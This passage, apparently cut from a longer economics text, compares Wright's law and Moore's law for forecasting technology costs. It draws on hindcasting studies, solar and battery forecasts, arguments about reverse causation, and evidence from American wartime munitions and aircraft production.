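Suppose output starts to grow by 50% a year instead of 25%, while research spending and the size of factories and batches stay the same. Whether the cost trend steepens depends on the mechanism:

| Source of the savings | Effect on the cost trend over time |
|---|---|
| Trials that come with each unit made | Steepens over several years as growth in cumulative production catches up |
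| Stretching a plant to record output | Steepens immediately, but only while output keeps setting records |
| Larger factories and batches | No change until factories or batches grow faster too |
| Research encouraged by expected sales | No change until research increases, which may happen before output does |
| Cheaper raw materials | No predictable change, and extra demand may raise prices |

Faster growth in sales usually leads companies to build larger factories and spend more on research, so it can also be the original cause of a bend in the third and fourth cases. The link is weaker when companies expect a boom to be short, because they have little reason to pay for research or a larger factory that would need years of high sales to recover its cost. Any learning that comes from making each unit would still continue.

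## Tests of which law forecasts better

Forecasters can test which law predicts costs better without knowing which mechanism lowers costs. The usual method is hindcasting, in which an analyst picks a past date, fits each law only to data from before that date, and scores its forecasts against the costs that followed.

Nagy and colleagues made the first large comparison of this kind. They collected cost and production records for 62 technologies, mostly from published research, government reports and market studies. The products ranged from chemicals and transistors to beer, and the series ran from 10 to 39 years without gaps. The team then tested six rules:

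| Rule | What cost depends on | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright with a lag | Cumulative production up to the previous year | No clear weakness |
| Moore | The date | Slightly worse at long range |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and earlier cumulative production | Worse at long range |
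| Nordhaus | The date and cumulative production | Fitted the past well but forecast badly |

### How the scoring worked

Nagy and colleagues measured each error as the logarithm of the actual cost minus the logarithm of the forecast, so a forecast of twice the actual cost counts the same as a forecast of half. Simply averaging the errors would have been misleading, because long-range forecasts miss by more than short-range ones and forecasts made a year apart share most of their data. The team instead fitted one statistical model to all 37,745 errors from the rules other than Nordhaus's. In this model, the square root of the error's size rises in a straight line with the number of years ahead:

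root error = intercept + slope × years ahead

The intercept and the slope each have a part that depends on the law and a part that depends on the technology. For the five laws, the intercepts were between 0.16 and 0.19 and the slopes between 0.024 and 0.028. Nagy and colleagues report a typical slope of 0.025 as "2.5% per year", but this figure applies to the square root of a logarithm, not to the cost. With base-ten logarithms and an intercept of 0.17, a forecast with that slope typically misses by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and 2.8 after twenty.

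Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between laws. At that intercept, a twenty-year forecast would typically miss by a factor of 2.6 for the law with the lowest slope and 3.4 for the law with the highest. For the technologies, the corresponding factors are about 1.2 and 9. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. A forecaster therefore gains much more from knowing how predictable a technology has been than from choosing the right law.

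Some differences between the laws were still statistically significant. Goddard's rule had the highest intercept, which suggests that cumulative production contains information that annual production lacks. But its disadvantage was small, so economies of scale may still explain much of the fall in costs. Few products in the database had large falls in annual output, which would have tested Goddard's rule more severely. The rule that combines annual and cumulative production had a steeper slope than Wright's law, probably because its extra parameter let it fit noise in the past data. The evidence against Moore's law was borderline.

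Wright's law and Moore's law forecast about equally well because production grew steadily. Nagy and colleagues separately measured each technology's rate of cost decline, growth rate of cumulative production, and learning exponent. The learning exponents clustered tightly around the ratio of the cost decline rate to the production growth rate, as Sahal's derivation predicts for exponential growth. Production fit exponential growth very well for some technologies and rather poorly for others, but the database didn't contain enough clear departures from exponential growth to distinguish the two laws.

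### Where the errors come from

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated Moore's law as a random walk with drift and tested it on 53 technologies. In this model, each year's cost is the previous year's cost, reduced at the average rate and changed by a random shock. Later years do not undo the shock, so errors accumulate.

Lafond and colleagues applied the same approach to Wright's law, using 51 of those products. Instead of fitting a line to the levels of cost and production, they related the annual change in cost to the annual change in cumulative production, both in logarithms. Their forecasts start from the last observed cost, whereas those of Nagy and colleagues start from a fitted line, which may already be some distance from it. In the main test, they estimated the exponent from only five annual changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead. They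 also derived how large the errors should be if Wright's law is correct:

expected squared error = σ² × [n + (n²/k) × f²/(p² + s²)]

Here n is the number of years ahead and k is the number of annual changes used to estimate the exponent. The variance of the annual cost shocks is σ². The average growth rate of cumulative production is p in the past and f in the future, and s is the standard deviation of past growth.

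The first term in the brackets, n, comes from future shocks, one for each year. The second term comes from error in the estimated exponent. It shrinks as k rises, because more data give a better estimate, but grows with the square of n, because the forecast applies the same mistaken exponent to every future year.

The two laws can differ in the final fraction. If cumulative production grew steadily in the past and continues at the same rate, s is zero and f equals p. The fraction is then 1, and the formula is identical to Farmer and Lafond's for Moore's law. If past growth fluctuated, s is positive and the second term shrinks, because an analyst can estimate the effect of production more precisely when its growth has varied. So even if Wright's law is true, it can forecast better than Moore's law only if production growth changes.

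For a ten-year forecast from five annual changes, the brackets contain 10 + 20 = 30 under steady growth. If past growth fluctuated so much that s equalled p, they would contain 20, making the typical error 18% smaller. Real products rarely come close to this. Growth in cumulative solar panel production averaged 0.318, with a standard deviation of 0.133, enough to reduce the typical error by only about 5%. For milk, the standard deviation was close to zero.

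When Lafond and colleagues compared the actual forecasts, the two laws usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's law did slightly better, mainly at the longest ranges, where there were few forecasts. Shocks in neighbouring years tended to be similar. Allowing for this raised the expected squared error of a long forecast by about 37%, and the observed errors then matched the theory reasonably well.

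Wright's law did not always fit better when production fluctuated. Cumulative production grew most erratically for laser diodes and wind turbines, but Moore's law explained slightly more of the annual variation in cost for both. Output of titanium sponge, a raw form of the metal, also fluctuated widely, and there Wright's law fit better, with a typical unexplained change of 0.075, compared with 0.099 for Moore's law. These comparisons use each product's full record, so they measure fit rather than forecasting accuracy.

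### Two trends that may be unrelated

Any two series that rise or fall steadily will be closely correlated, even if they have nothing to do with each other. Statisticians call the result a spurious regression. One warning sign is a close fit with errors that persist from year to year. Lafond and colleagues found this sign in about half of their products when they fitted levels of cost to levels of cumulative production, which was one reason they used annual changes instead.

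They acknowledge in a footnote that this isn't a good solution. Their regression has no separate term for an exogenous time trend, so when production grows steadily, the regression still attributes the whole average fall in cost to production. They show that their forecast errors are compatible with Wright's law but do not test whether a spurious relationship could have produced similar errors.

The choice of products also limits the results. The data come from published studies of experience curves, and the costs of all 51 products had fallen significantly. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) report in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that inflation-adjusted costs have stayed roughly constant for the vast majority of technologies. The tests therefore don't show how well either law would predict which few technologies will become cheaper.

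### An earlier test with a clear winner

An earlier study, Alberth's *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (2007), found a large difference between the laws. Alberth tested experience curves on 12 products, including gas turbines, Brazilian ethanol, memory chips and the Ford Model T. He fitted a curve to the first two data points, forecast the price after one to six further doublings of cumulative production, then added the next data point and repeated the process.

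The errors averaged close to zero on a logarithmic scale. For forecasts six doublings ahead, the average error was only about 5%, compared with the 74% drop in cost that a 20% learning rate would produce over six doublings. But large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, and only four of the products had enough data for forecasts that long. For electricity from gas plants that also use their waste heat, forecasts two doublings ahead ranged from 18% too low to 10% too high. The cost fell by only 22% over the whole record of almost four doublings.

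A cost forecast that is unbiased on a logarithmic scale is biased in money terms. If the forecast is $100 and the actual cost is equally likely to be $50 or $200, the errors cancel on the logarithmic scale, but the average cost is $125. Consistent with this, Alberth found that experience curves tended to underestimate future costs in money terms, and that the bias grew with the number of doublings.

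In the published version of *Forecasting technology costs via the experience curve*, Alberth (2008) also used time as a predictor and found forecasts based on cumulative capacity "vastly superior". The later studies used far more products and measured the forecast range in years instead of doublings, but the results more likely disagree because production growth was less steady in Alberth's data. He observed that each doubling of cumulative production generally took longer as a technology matured. If Wright's law holds, costs then fall more slowly over time, so a forecaster who extends the earlier trend will overestimate how fast they fall.

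The treatment of early production may also have contributed. Lafond and colleagues corrected for units made before each record began. For the factory with 400 unrecorded units, the correction replaces apparent growth of 125%, then 69%, then 51% with a steady 25%. This brings the two laws' forecasts closer together, and it can hide a real difference between them if early production did not grow at a constant rate.

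### Knowing future production in advance

All three comparisons gave Wright's law an advantage by using actual production figures for the forecast period, which real forecasters don't have. A Moore's law forecast for 2030 requires only past costs and the date, while a Wright's law forecast also requires the number of units that will have been made by then.

Errors in forecasting production can lead to large errors in forecasting costs. At a learning exponent of 0.322, a forecaster who expects cumulative production to grow by 25% a year for a decade, when it actually grows by 50%, will overestimate the final cost by about 80%. Alberth describes early forecasts of solar costs that erred in the opposite direction. They assumed that recent growth would continue, sometimes at rates as high as 50% a year. It did not, which partly explains why the cost forecasts were inaccurate.

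Future production can also be a clue to future prices. Suppose an unexpected invention makes solar panels cheaper in 2015 and sales rise as a result. A forecaster working in 2010 couldn't know this, but the test applies Wright's law to actual production data, which include the extra sales. Those sales would lower the forecast, bringing it closer to the correct price, even if making more panels had no effect on cost. So even if Wright's law clearly forecast better in a hindcast, that would not prove that production lowers costs.

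A tie is even less informative about why costs fall. As long as production grows steadily, the test scores would look the same whether the cause is production, the passage of time or both, no matter how many products the analysts included.

The two laws' forecast scores can differ only when production growth changes, and for solar panels the difference could become large. Suppose the logarithmic growth rate of cumulative production doubled from 0.318 to 0.636 (from 37% to 89% a year) and stayed there for a decade. If Wright's law were true, with the exponent that Lafond and colleagues estimated, the Moore's law cost forecast would end up about 3.3 times too high.

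Wright's law forecasts would also become less precise. In the error formula, doubling f quadruples the part of the squared error that comes from the estimated exponent. With 40 annual changes in the data, a ten-year solar forecast would still typically be within a factor of about 1.9, and Wright's law would have a clear advantage. With only five years of data, a forecaster could miss by more than a factor of 1.9 even if the law were true.

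### Forecasts made before the fact

In their 2013 paper, Nagy and colleagues also forecast the cost of electricity from residential solar systems. They applied Moore's law to data from 1977 to 2009 and predicted 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 (range 3 to 12 cents) and 2 cents in 2030 (range 0.4 to 11 cents). The ranges show the size of a typical error and are not confidence limits.

Solar costs had risen in the years before the forecast, partly because materials had become more expensive. The forecast assumed that this rise was temporary and that costs would return to their long-term trend of falling about 10% a year. To return to the trend by 2020, costs had to fall faster than that for a while. Way and colleagues report that they fell by 15% a year between 2010 and 2020.

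That supports the forecast's direction but does not directly test the 6 cents, because the 15% is for the cost of building solar systems of all kinds, and the cost of the electricity also depends on finance and sunshine. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, find that solar costs differ between countries by about a factor of ten. The forecast range of 3 to 12 cents spans a factor of four, so a household system could fall within it in one country and outside it in another.

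Simple extrapolation did much better than the energy models that governments consulted at the time. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 model scenarios for the cost of solar systems between 2010 and 2020. On average, the scenarios had costs falling by 2.6% a year, and none had them falling by as much as 6%. At 2.6% a year, costs in 2020 would have been almost four times their actual level. A 2010 forecast based on Wright's law was far more accurate.

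Many of these models also use Wright's law, but their builders add minimum costs and limits on how fast people can install new technologies. Solar costs repeatedly fell below the minimums, so the models' poor record is evidence against the added constraints more than against Wright's law. However, the builders generally describe their results as projections for given policies, not forecasts.

Way and colleagues tested their own version of Wright's law on solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. They again used actual deployment as an input to the forecasts. For the first three technologies, most later costs fell within the forecasts' 95% ranges. The electrolyser forecasts were less accurate, and their ranges were wide because the record was short and volatile. Their forecasts from 2020 onwards extend to 2050, so most of them can't be checked yet.

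*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared both laws with estimates previously collected from experts, checking forecasts for six energy technologies against costs in 2019. The laws' central forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and the laws' ranges contained those costs much more often. But almost all the forecasts, including those from both laws, underestimated progress.

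If only deployment growth had changed, Moore's law would have missed the faster fall in costs, but Wright's law should have captured it when given the actual deployment. Underestimates of the fall under both laws suggest that something else changed too, unless the deployment figures used for the Wright forecasts were too low. Meng and colleagues point to structural change across the energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, acknowledges that the six technologies are not six independent tests, because their costs are correlated and the results cover one period.

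Experts have also overestimated future battery prices. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes 1,100 expert forecasts related to electric trucks, which put battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Prices reached that level in 2024. The experience curve for batteries fits closely, with costs falling 28% per doubling of cumulative production. But because production has also grown by an almost constant 60% a year, Moore's law would have fitted nearly as well.

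The same paper forecasts a battery price of $27 in 2050, which would take four doublings of cumulative production from a price of $100. At 60% growth a year, four doublings take only about six years, so the forecast makes sense only if production grows much more slowly in the future. The date at which batteries reach $27 depends mainly on the assumed growth rate.

### When solar growth slows

Solar power will eventually provide a test of the two laws, because their forecasts will diverge when growth in its production slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036 if their current growth continued, so growth must slow before then.

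Their central forecast for 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law and $12 to $15 under Wright's law. They regard the choice between the laws as an open question. Solar data alone may not settle it even by 2050, because Way and colleagues give a 95% range of roughly $2 to $40 for that year, assuming a fast move away from fossil fuels.

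## Rival explanations of the same correlation

A forecaster who expects production to keep growing at a steady rate doesn't need to choose between the two laws, because both predict nearly the same cost. The choice does matter to a government that subsidises solar panels to make them cheaper. If the price would have fallen just as fast without the subsidy, the money bought more panels but didn't speed up the fall in price. Lafond and colleagues point out that Wright's law can guide policy only if experience causes costs to fall.

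In *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, Nordhaus (2014) warns of major problems with using experience curves in energy and climate models. One is that lower prices also increase production, because cheaper goods sell better. A plot of cost against cumulative production mixes this effect with any effect of production on cost, and fitting a straight line to the points can't separate the two.

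### A learning rate without learning

Suppose cost falls at an exogenous rate h (the mixed model's d), price moves with cost, and production affects neither. Output then grows at the rate

g = z + ε × h

Here z is the growth in demand that would have occurred at an unchanged price, for example because incomes rose. The price elasticity ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Under steady growth, as in Sahal's derivation, the exponent of the experience curve is the rate of cost decline divided by the growth rate of production:

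fitted exponent = h / (εh + z)

If h is 5%, ε is 1 and z is 10%, production grows by 15% a year and the fitted exponent is 0.33. That corresponds to an apparent learning rate of about 21%, close to the usual figures for aircraft and solar panels, even though the example assumes no learning from production.

If production does lower cost, with a true exponent b, the fitted exponent becomes

(h + b × z) / (εh + z)

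With the same values of h, ε and z, a true learning rate of 10% would look like 26%.

The data would be identical if production alone caused the fall in cost, with h at zero and b at 0.33. Outside demand would still add 10% a year to production and the falling price another 5%, for a total of 15%. Cost would fall at a third of that rate, or 5% a year. The data from the two cases diverge only when something changes. The rates in the table are logarithmic and apply once cumulative production is growing at the new growth rate of output.

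| What lowers cost | Outside growth in demand | Fall in cost | Growth of production | Apparent learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar only, h = 5% | 10% | 5% | 15% | 21% |
| Production only, b = 0.33 | 10% | 5% | 15% | 21% |
| Calendar only, h = 5% | 20% | 5% | 25% | 13% |
| Production only, b = 0.33 | 20% | 10% | 30% | 21% |
| Calendar only, h = 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 29% |

When demand grows faster for reasons unrelated to price, cost falls faster only if production lowers cost. Researchers therefore look for these surges in demand, such as wartime orders and subsidies.

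### When the fall in cost comes first

In the last row of the table, faster technological improvement causes faster production growth, rather than the other way round. The technology starts to improve twice as fast for some outside reason, so the price falls faster and sales growth rises from 15% to 20% a year. A chart of cost and production against time shows cost falling faster and production growing faster, and a reader who already believes Wright's law will mistake the production boom for the cause.

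Replotting against cumulative production would expose the mistake here, because the experience curve steepens from an apparent learning rate of 21% to one of 29%. But this test fails if demand grows only because the price falls, so that z is zero. The fitted exponent is then 1/ε whatever the value of h, and the experience curve is a demand curve with its axes swapped. With an elasticity of 3, doubling h from 5% to 10% raises production growth from 15% to 30%. The exponent is 0.33 both before and after the bend, even though production had no effect on cost.

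Timing helps somewhat in telling these explanations apart. Under Wright's law, output accelerates first, and cost follows over several years as cumulative production catches up. If cost moves first, it is at first falling at 10% a year while cumulative production is still growing at only 15%. The apparent learning rate jumps to 37% and then drifts back towards 21%, as growth in cumulative production takes about 3.7 years to make half of its adjustment. A few noisy annual prices could easily hide this pattern. Manufacturers may also build factories because they expect to cut prices later, in which case production grows first even though the expected improvement caused the growth.

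The cost of rocket launches began falling faster years before the launch boom, as reverse causation predicts. This timing alone doesn't prove that cheaper launches caused the boom.

### Correcting for the effect of price on sales

*Bending the learning curve* (Witajewski-Baltvilks, Verdolini and Tavoni, 2015) works out how much reverse causation distorts integrated assessment models, which represent the economy and the climate together to compare policies. These models predict how much solar or wind capacity the world will install and then use an experience curve to predict what that capacity will cost.

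In one of their examples, capacity has no effect on cost. The price of energy rises by 10%, which raises capacity by 20%. In the same period, a chance discovery cuts the cost of the technology by 10%, which raises capacity by another 20%. Researchers see that capacity has risen by 40% and cost has fallen by 10%, and they estimate a Wright's law exponent of 0.25. A tax then raises the energy price by 20%, which raises capacity by another 40%. The researchers forecast a further 10% fall in cost, but there is no second discovery, so the cost doesn't change.

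In another of their examples, capacity again has no effect on cost, but expensive energy now encourages research as well as installation. A 10% rise in the energy price brings 20% more capacity and, through research, a 1% lower cost. The resulting exponent of 0.05 does not measure any effect of capacity on cost, but it correctly forecasts a 2% fall in cost when a tax raises the energy price by 20%, because the tax stimulates research and installation in the same proportions as before. The forecast would fail under a subsidy for installation alone, which would add capacity without the accompanying research. Good forecasts under familiar conditions are therefore poor evidence about what a new policy would achieve.

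Witajewski-Baltvilks and colleagues then tried to remove the effect of cost on capacity from data for 1990 to 2012. They predicted each year's capacity in 34 industrialised countries from earlier energy prices and a count of renewable energy policies. They compared American solar panel and wind turbine prices with this predicted capacity instead of actual capacity.

| Technology | Exponent with actual capacity | Exponent with predicted capacity |
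|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 0.161 (learning rate 10.6%) | 0.254 (learning rate 16.1%) |
| Wind turbines | 0.051 (learning rate 3.5%) | 0.053 (learning rate 3.6%) |

The solar learning rates in the paper itself are 12% and 19%, which correspond to 2^b − 1 instead of 1 − 2^(−b).

The correction raised the solar exponent, although it should have lowered it if reverse causation had been the only problem. Witajewski-Baltvilks and colleagues suggest that a second error outweighed the first, because much of the growth in capacity was unrelated to the energy prices and policies they measured, and this unrelated variation flattens the fitted line. With only 22 annual prices, the difference between the two solar exponents is not statistically significant, but it has a large effect on cost projections over a century. When they put both exponents into one integrated assessment model, solar installation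 costs in 2100 were 25% of today's with the lower exponent and 12% with the higher one.

The wind estimates are fragile. Neither full-period exponent is clearly different from zero, partly because material prices pushed turbine prices up after 2004. In data up to 2004, the exponent is 0.210 with actual capacity and 0.187 with predicted capacity. Reverse causation would produce a drop in this direction, but the drop is small and based on 14 annual observations.

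None of this answers Nordhaus's objection, because the method is designed to find the exponent that forecasts best within a particular model. Witajewski-Baltvilks and colleagues say that it does not isolate the causal effect of capacity. It also requires a stable relation between the policies they measured and the causes of cost they left out. If governments kept adding policies while cost fell along an exogenous time trend, predicted capacity would rise as cost fell, and the corrected exponent would be as spurious as the original.

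### Improvement without production

A technology that improved while nobody was selling it would challenge Wright's law more directly. Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, examined 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly before any commercial production. They attribute the improvements to research and development that created new materials, changed production processes, and made device features smaller. For example, the new materials that made the record superconducting temperature rise faster in the 1980s came from laboratory research, not factory production.

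These cases refute the idea that only commercial production can improve a technology. They don't show how common such improvement is, because Funk and Magee chose technologies that had improved and left out products that sat in the laboratory for decades without getting better. A defender of Wright's law can reply that laboratories also make things. A team that goes from one test device to 1,024 has doubled its cumulative output ten times, which at a 20% learning rate would cut cost by 89%, even though its commercial output is zero. But this defence changes what counts as production. The 1,024 devices matter because each one was an experiment, as in Muth's search model, and the team might have learned very little from making 1,024 identical devices for sale.

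In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016) collected performance records for 28 technological domains. They fitted each domain with an exponential trend over time and with a power law in patents, their measure of effort. They judged fit by r², the share of the variation in the data that a fitted line accounts for. The exponential trend had an r² above 0.7 in all 28 domains, while the power law had an r² below 0.5 in nine of them.

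In the working-paper version, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) report that performance still rose exponentially where the number of patents did not. Sahal's relation, which predicts the exponent from the two growth rates, gave poor estimates in those cases. They conclude that Moore's law better describes long-run progress across many designs, while an experience curve may suit a single design in a single factory. The B-17 is an example of the single-design case.

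If effort had driven progress in those domains, performance should have sped up or slowed down with it. The fact that it didn't is strong evidence against patents as the driver, but much weaker evidence against production, because Magee and colleagues had production data only for integrated circuits. Patents are also a rough measure of research, since a company can spend more on research without patenting more, or patent the same discovery several times. Such errors in measuring effort lower r² for the power law, but they don't affect the fit against time, because dates are known exactly.

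A trend can also bend sharply and still have a high r² against time. If the pace of improvement doubles halfway through a record, one straight line fitted to the whole record still has an r² of about 0.97. The results therefore don't establish that the 28 domains improved at constant rates. Magee and colleagues treat the exponential as a starting point for more complex descriptions, even where the fit is best. Even a perfectly steady trend wouldn't show that effort was irrelevant, since research effort on chips rose substantially while Moore's law held.

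### Widening the claim from production to inputs

The obvious reply to Funk and Magee is that laboratory research is an input too. Researchers need salaries, equipment and materials, and a technology might improve as a power of what people have spent on it, whether or not anyone sells it. Some energy economists already use a two-factor learning curve:

cost = a × X^(−b) × R^(−c)

Here X is cumulative capacity and R is accumulated research spending, for which they generally use public money. This version can accommodate improvement without production. It is also harder to pin down. Suppose capacity grows by 20% a year, research spending accumulates at 10% and cost falls by 6%. The following pairs of exponents all fit perfectly:

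| Capacity exponent b | Research exponent c | Fall in cost if research growth doubles to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 10% |
| 0 | 0.6 | 12% |

The claim can't be tested if its defenders can pick the input after seeing the results. Any quantity that grew exponentially while a technology improved exponentially will yield a power law, with an exponent set by the two growth rates. Magee and colleagues found that Sahal's relation held for patents and revenue as well as for cumulative production, and that the exponent depended on which one they used. If one input doesn't fit, defenders can usually find another, and if spending doesn't fit, they can always say that the quality of the research changed.

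Testing the wider claim requires choosing the input and how to count it before comparing it with progress, and estimating the exponent from the years before a bend. If accumulated research spending grew by 10% a year while cost fell by 5%, the exponent is 0.5. If spending growth then rose to 20%, cost should fall by about 10% a year after the lag. A fall of 15% would mean that technical returns had improved or that something uncounted had contributed. If cost kept falling at 5%, the extra spending had no effect and the earlier correlation was probably spurious.

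A slump in the input is just as informative, because progress should then slow. The domains where patents didn't grow exponentially would be a good place to check this, using direct records of spending and staff. If progress there continued at its old pace while every plausible input stagnated for a long time, the wider claim would be wrong for those technologies.

Nordhaus's objection applies to research as much as to production. Investors put money into technologies that are improving quickly, so a burst of progress can attract the spending that later appears to explain it. In his formula, ε would measure how investment responds to progress instead of how sales respond to price, and the algebra would be the same. A convincing test needs spending that changed for reasons unrelated to how well the technology was doing.

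## Wartime orders and subsidies as tests of cause

A natural experiment is an event outside researchers' control that changes one possible cause and leaves the others alone. Such an event can test whether production lowers cost only if it changes production for reasons unrelated to the product's cost and makes cumulative production grow faster at some times than at others. When cumulative production grows steadily, researchers cannot separate its effect on cost from the effect of time.

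A government that bought 25% more of a product every year, whatever the price, would meet only the first condition. Suppose instead that cumulative production grows by 10% in some months and 4% in others, and that cost falls by 2% in the fast months and 1.4% in the slow ones. Six more percentage points of growth go with a cost reduction that is 0.6 points larger, so the learning exponent is about 0.1. In the fast months, production growth therefore accounts for one point of the 2% fall, and the other point is a decline that occurs every month regardless of production.

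### American munitions, 1940 to 1945

The American government bought munitions on a scale that had little to do with their price. A review board wrote in 1943 that in war "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and American factories made about two-thirds of the equipment that both sides produced. In their study of wartime production, Lafond and colleagues report that officials had twelve criteria for placing contracts in 1940, including price. In March 1942 they cut the list to three: speed of delivery, saving the best factories for the hardest products, and choosing companies that needed the least new machinery.

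Production also stopped growing before the war ended. The online appendix by Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2021) shows that Army procurement levelled off in 1943 and 1944 and fell in 1945. Cumulative production therefore grew very quickly at first and slowly later. It was still correlated with time, but less closely than in most peacetime industries.

The team assembled three sets of records. The first contains monthly labour hours per unit for 152 products or plants, of which 124 are aircraft and 23 come from the Ford Motor Company's archive. The second contains an early and a late unit cost for 523 munitions, taken from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third contains price indices for War Department contracts. The team estimated prewar experience from historical production figures. They assumed that Americans had already made about twice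 as many trucks as they would make during the war, a fifth as many aircraft and almost no tanks.

For each set of records, Lafond and colleagues related changes in cost to changes in cumulative production and to the passage of time. They assumed that all products in a set shared one learning exponent and one exogenous time trend. The table gives the results from their 2020 working paper, with the exponents converted to learning rates.

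| Records | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the fall due to the time trend | Steepness if cumulative production grew twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 16.1% | 14.0% | 33% | 1.7 times |
| Unit costs | 6.6% | 3.7% | 60% | 1.4 times |
| Contract prices | 12.3% | 7.1% | 54% | 1.5 times |

In all three sets, a plain experience curve would have overstated the learning rate. Current monthly output made little difference once the regression included cumulative production and time, so the team found no convincing evidence of economies of scale. The team concluded in the published abstract that exogenous progress and experience mattered "in roughly similar proportions".

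The last column of the table follows from the mixed model, in which cost falls at the rate d + b × g. If the two parts are equal, d = b × g, and doubling g gives

(d + 2 × b × g) / (d + b × g) = 1.5

Doubling the growth of cumulative production therefore makes the cost trend over time about 1.5 times as steep, once any lag has passed. A cost that had been falling by 10% a year would fall by 14.6%, compared with 19% if production were the only cause. Growth would have to triple to make the trend twice as steep. If production stopped, cost would keep falling at half the old rate, as long as the exogenous trend lasted.

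### How firm is the half?

The equal split is an average of results that vary considerably. When Lafond and colleagues fitted levels of labour hours instead of monthly changes, the time trend accounted for less than a tenth of the fall, compared with a third in the table. They prefer monthly changes because the errors in levels persist from month to month. Other assumptions about pre-war production often raised the time trend's share, but shares above about 70% required implausible estimates. Across this range, doubling the growth of cumulative production would make the cost trend 1.3 to 1.9 times as steep.

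The contract prices are the weakest of the three sets. The regression uses only seven series, and the estimated effect of experience just misses conventional statistical significance. Lafond and colleagues left out the Quartermaster branch, which bought common goods such as clothing at rising prices. When they allowed each remaining series its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, although the new estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original one.

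It is also unclear what the time trend measures. In the labour-hours data it is about 23% a year, which is very fast for progress arriving from the rest of the economy. Meanwhile, total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) was falling in American manufacturing, by 5.1% a year between 1941 and 1945 according to *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*. War production may therefore have caused part of the "exogenous" trend, for example if plants copied each other's methods as they all expanded. In that case production's true share would be more than half.

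Lafond and colleagues looked for such spillovers by adding total war spending to the regression, but its effects were inconsistent and rarely significant. Research may bias the split the other way, because military research grew rapidly during the war and the team had no monthly research figures for individual products. Some savings that came from research may therefore be counted as effects of experience.

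### Machinery and quality in the shipyards

Labour hours can fall because a company buys more machinery, even if nobody has learned anything. This problem is especially clear for the Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel. American yards built more than 2,400 of them between late 1941 and the end of 1944. Leonard Rapping (1965) attributed the large fall in hours per ship to learning by workers and organisations. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 2001) used National Archives records of investment and ship quality that earlier researchers had lacked.

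Thompson re-estimated the rate of learning with the new investment data included. According to Lafond and colleagues, the results showed that earlier work had greatly overestimated learning, and that labour productivity rose mostly because the yards had more capital. Thompson also found that part of the measured gain came from lower quality. Hours saved through worse welding would appear as progress on an experience curve, even though they don't make a ship cheaper in any useful sense.

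Orders could still have caused much of the saving, because a yard with hundreds of ships to deliver has good reason to buy machinery. But the savings would have depended on that investment, and building more ships with the same equipment would not have produced further savings like them. Costs would also have fallen less than labour hours, because the machinery costs money. In the munitions data, labour hours fell by 6.6% a month while unit costs and contract prices fell by only about 0.8%. Lafond and colleagues mention extra capital as one possible reason for the gap. Another is that the labour data come mostly from aircraft, which improved unusually quickly.

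### Aircraft plants short of capacity

The war determined how many aircraft the government bought, but officials chose which plants would build them, and they favoured plants they expected to deliver quickly. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, found signs of this in aircraft manufacturers' monthly reports to the Army Air Forces. Production lines with more cumulative output had already been more productive than others during the previous twelve months, and their advantage did not grow afterwards. An ordinary learning regression would treat this earlier advantage as a result of experience.

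Orders may go to plants because they are more productive. This is a serious objection to the labour-hours results of Lafond and colleagues, since most of those series track an aircraft model at a single plant. The researchers acknowledge that the prospect of repeat orders weakens their argument for individual companies. Using changes over time instead of comparing levels helps, but a plant whose productivity is improving quickly can still attract more orders. The objection is weaker for the 523 munitions, whose production figures cover national output.

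Ilzetzki used only the part of each line's output that he could predict from military strategy. He sorted aircraft into six broad types, including bombers, fighters, trainers and transports. For a bomber line at one plant, he took the number of bombers that all other lines produced that month. If that number rose, the armed forces probably wanted more bombers for reasons unrelated to that line. In August 1943, for example, the United States lost 60 of the 376 bombers it sent to raid Schweinfurt in Germany. The targets were beyond the range of escort fighters, and the losses strengthened the case for buying more fighters, regardless of how efficiently plants made them.

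Economists call a variable used this way an instrument. It works only if its entire effect on the outcome comes through the supposed cause. Here, a rise in overall demand for bombers must affect one plant's productivity only by bringing that plant more orders. This condition could fail if new methods were spreading through all bomber plants but not fighter plants.

Within a year, each additional 1% of demand raised output per hour by about a third of 1%. Total factor productivity rose by a similar amount, even after Ilzetzki accounted for factory floor space, the number of shifts and investment in equipment. Investment therefore explains much less of the productivity gain here than in Thompson's shipyards. If the same relationship held for a doubling of demand, hours per aircraft would fall by about 21%, but the regressions measure much smaller changes in demand.

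The gains depended on how busy a plant already was. Ilzetzki measured this by comparing each plant's operating hours with the hours it could have run around the clock with its main shift fully staffed. Among plants above the median on this measure at the start of the records, extra demand raised output per hour by 60% more than at other plants, and total factor productivity by twice as much. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". A plant that is already stretched gains more from finding a better method than one with spare capacity, which can fill new orders by adding shifts.

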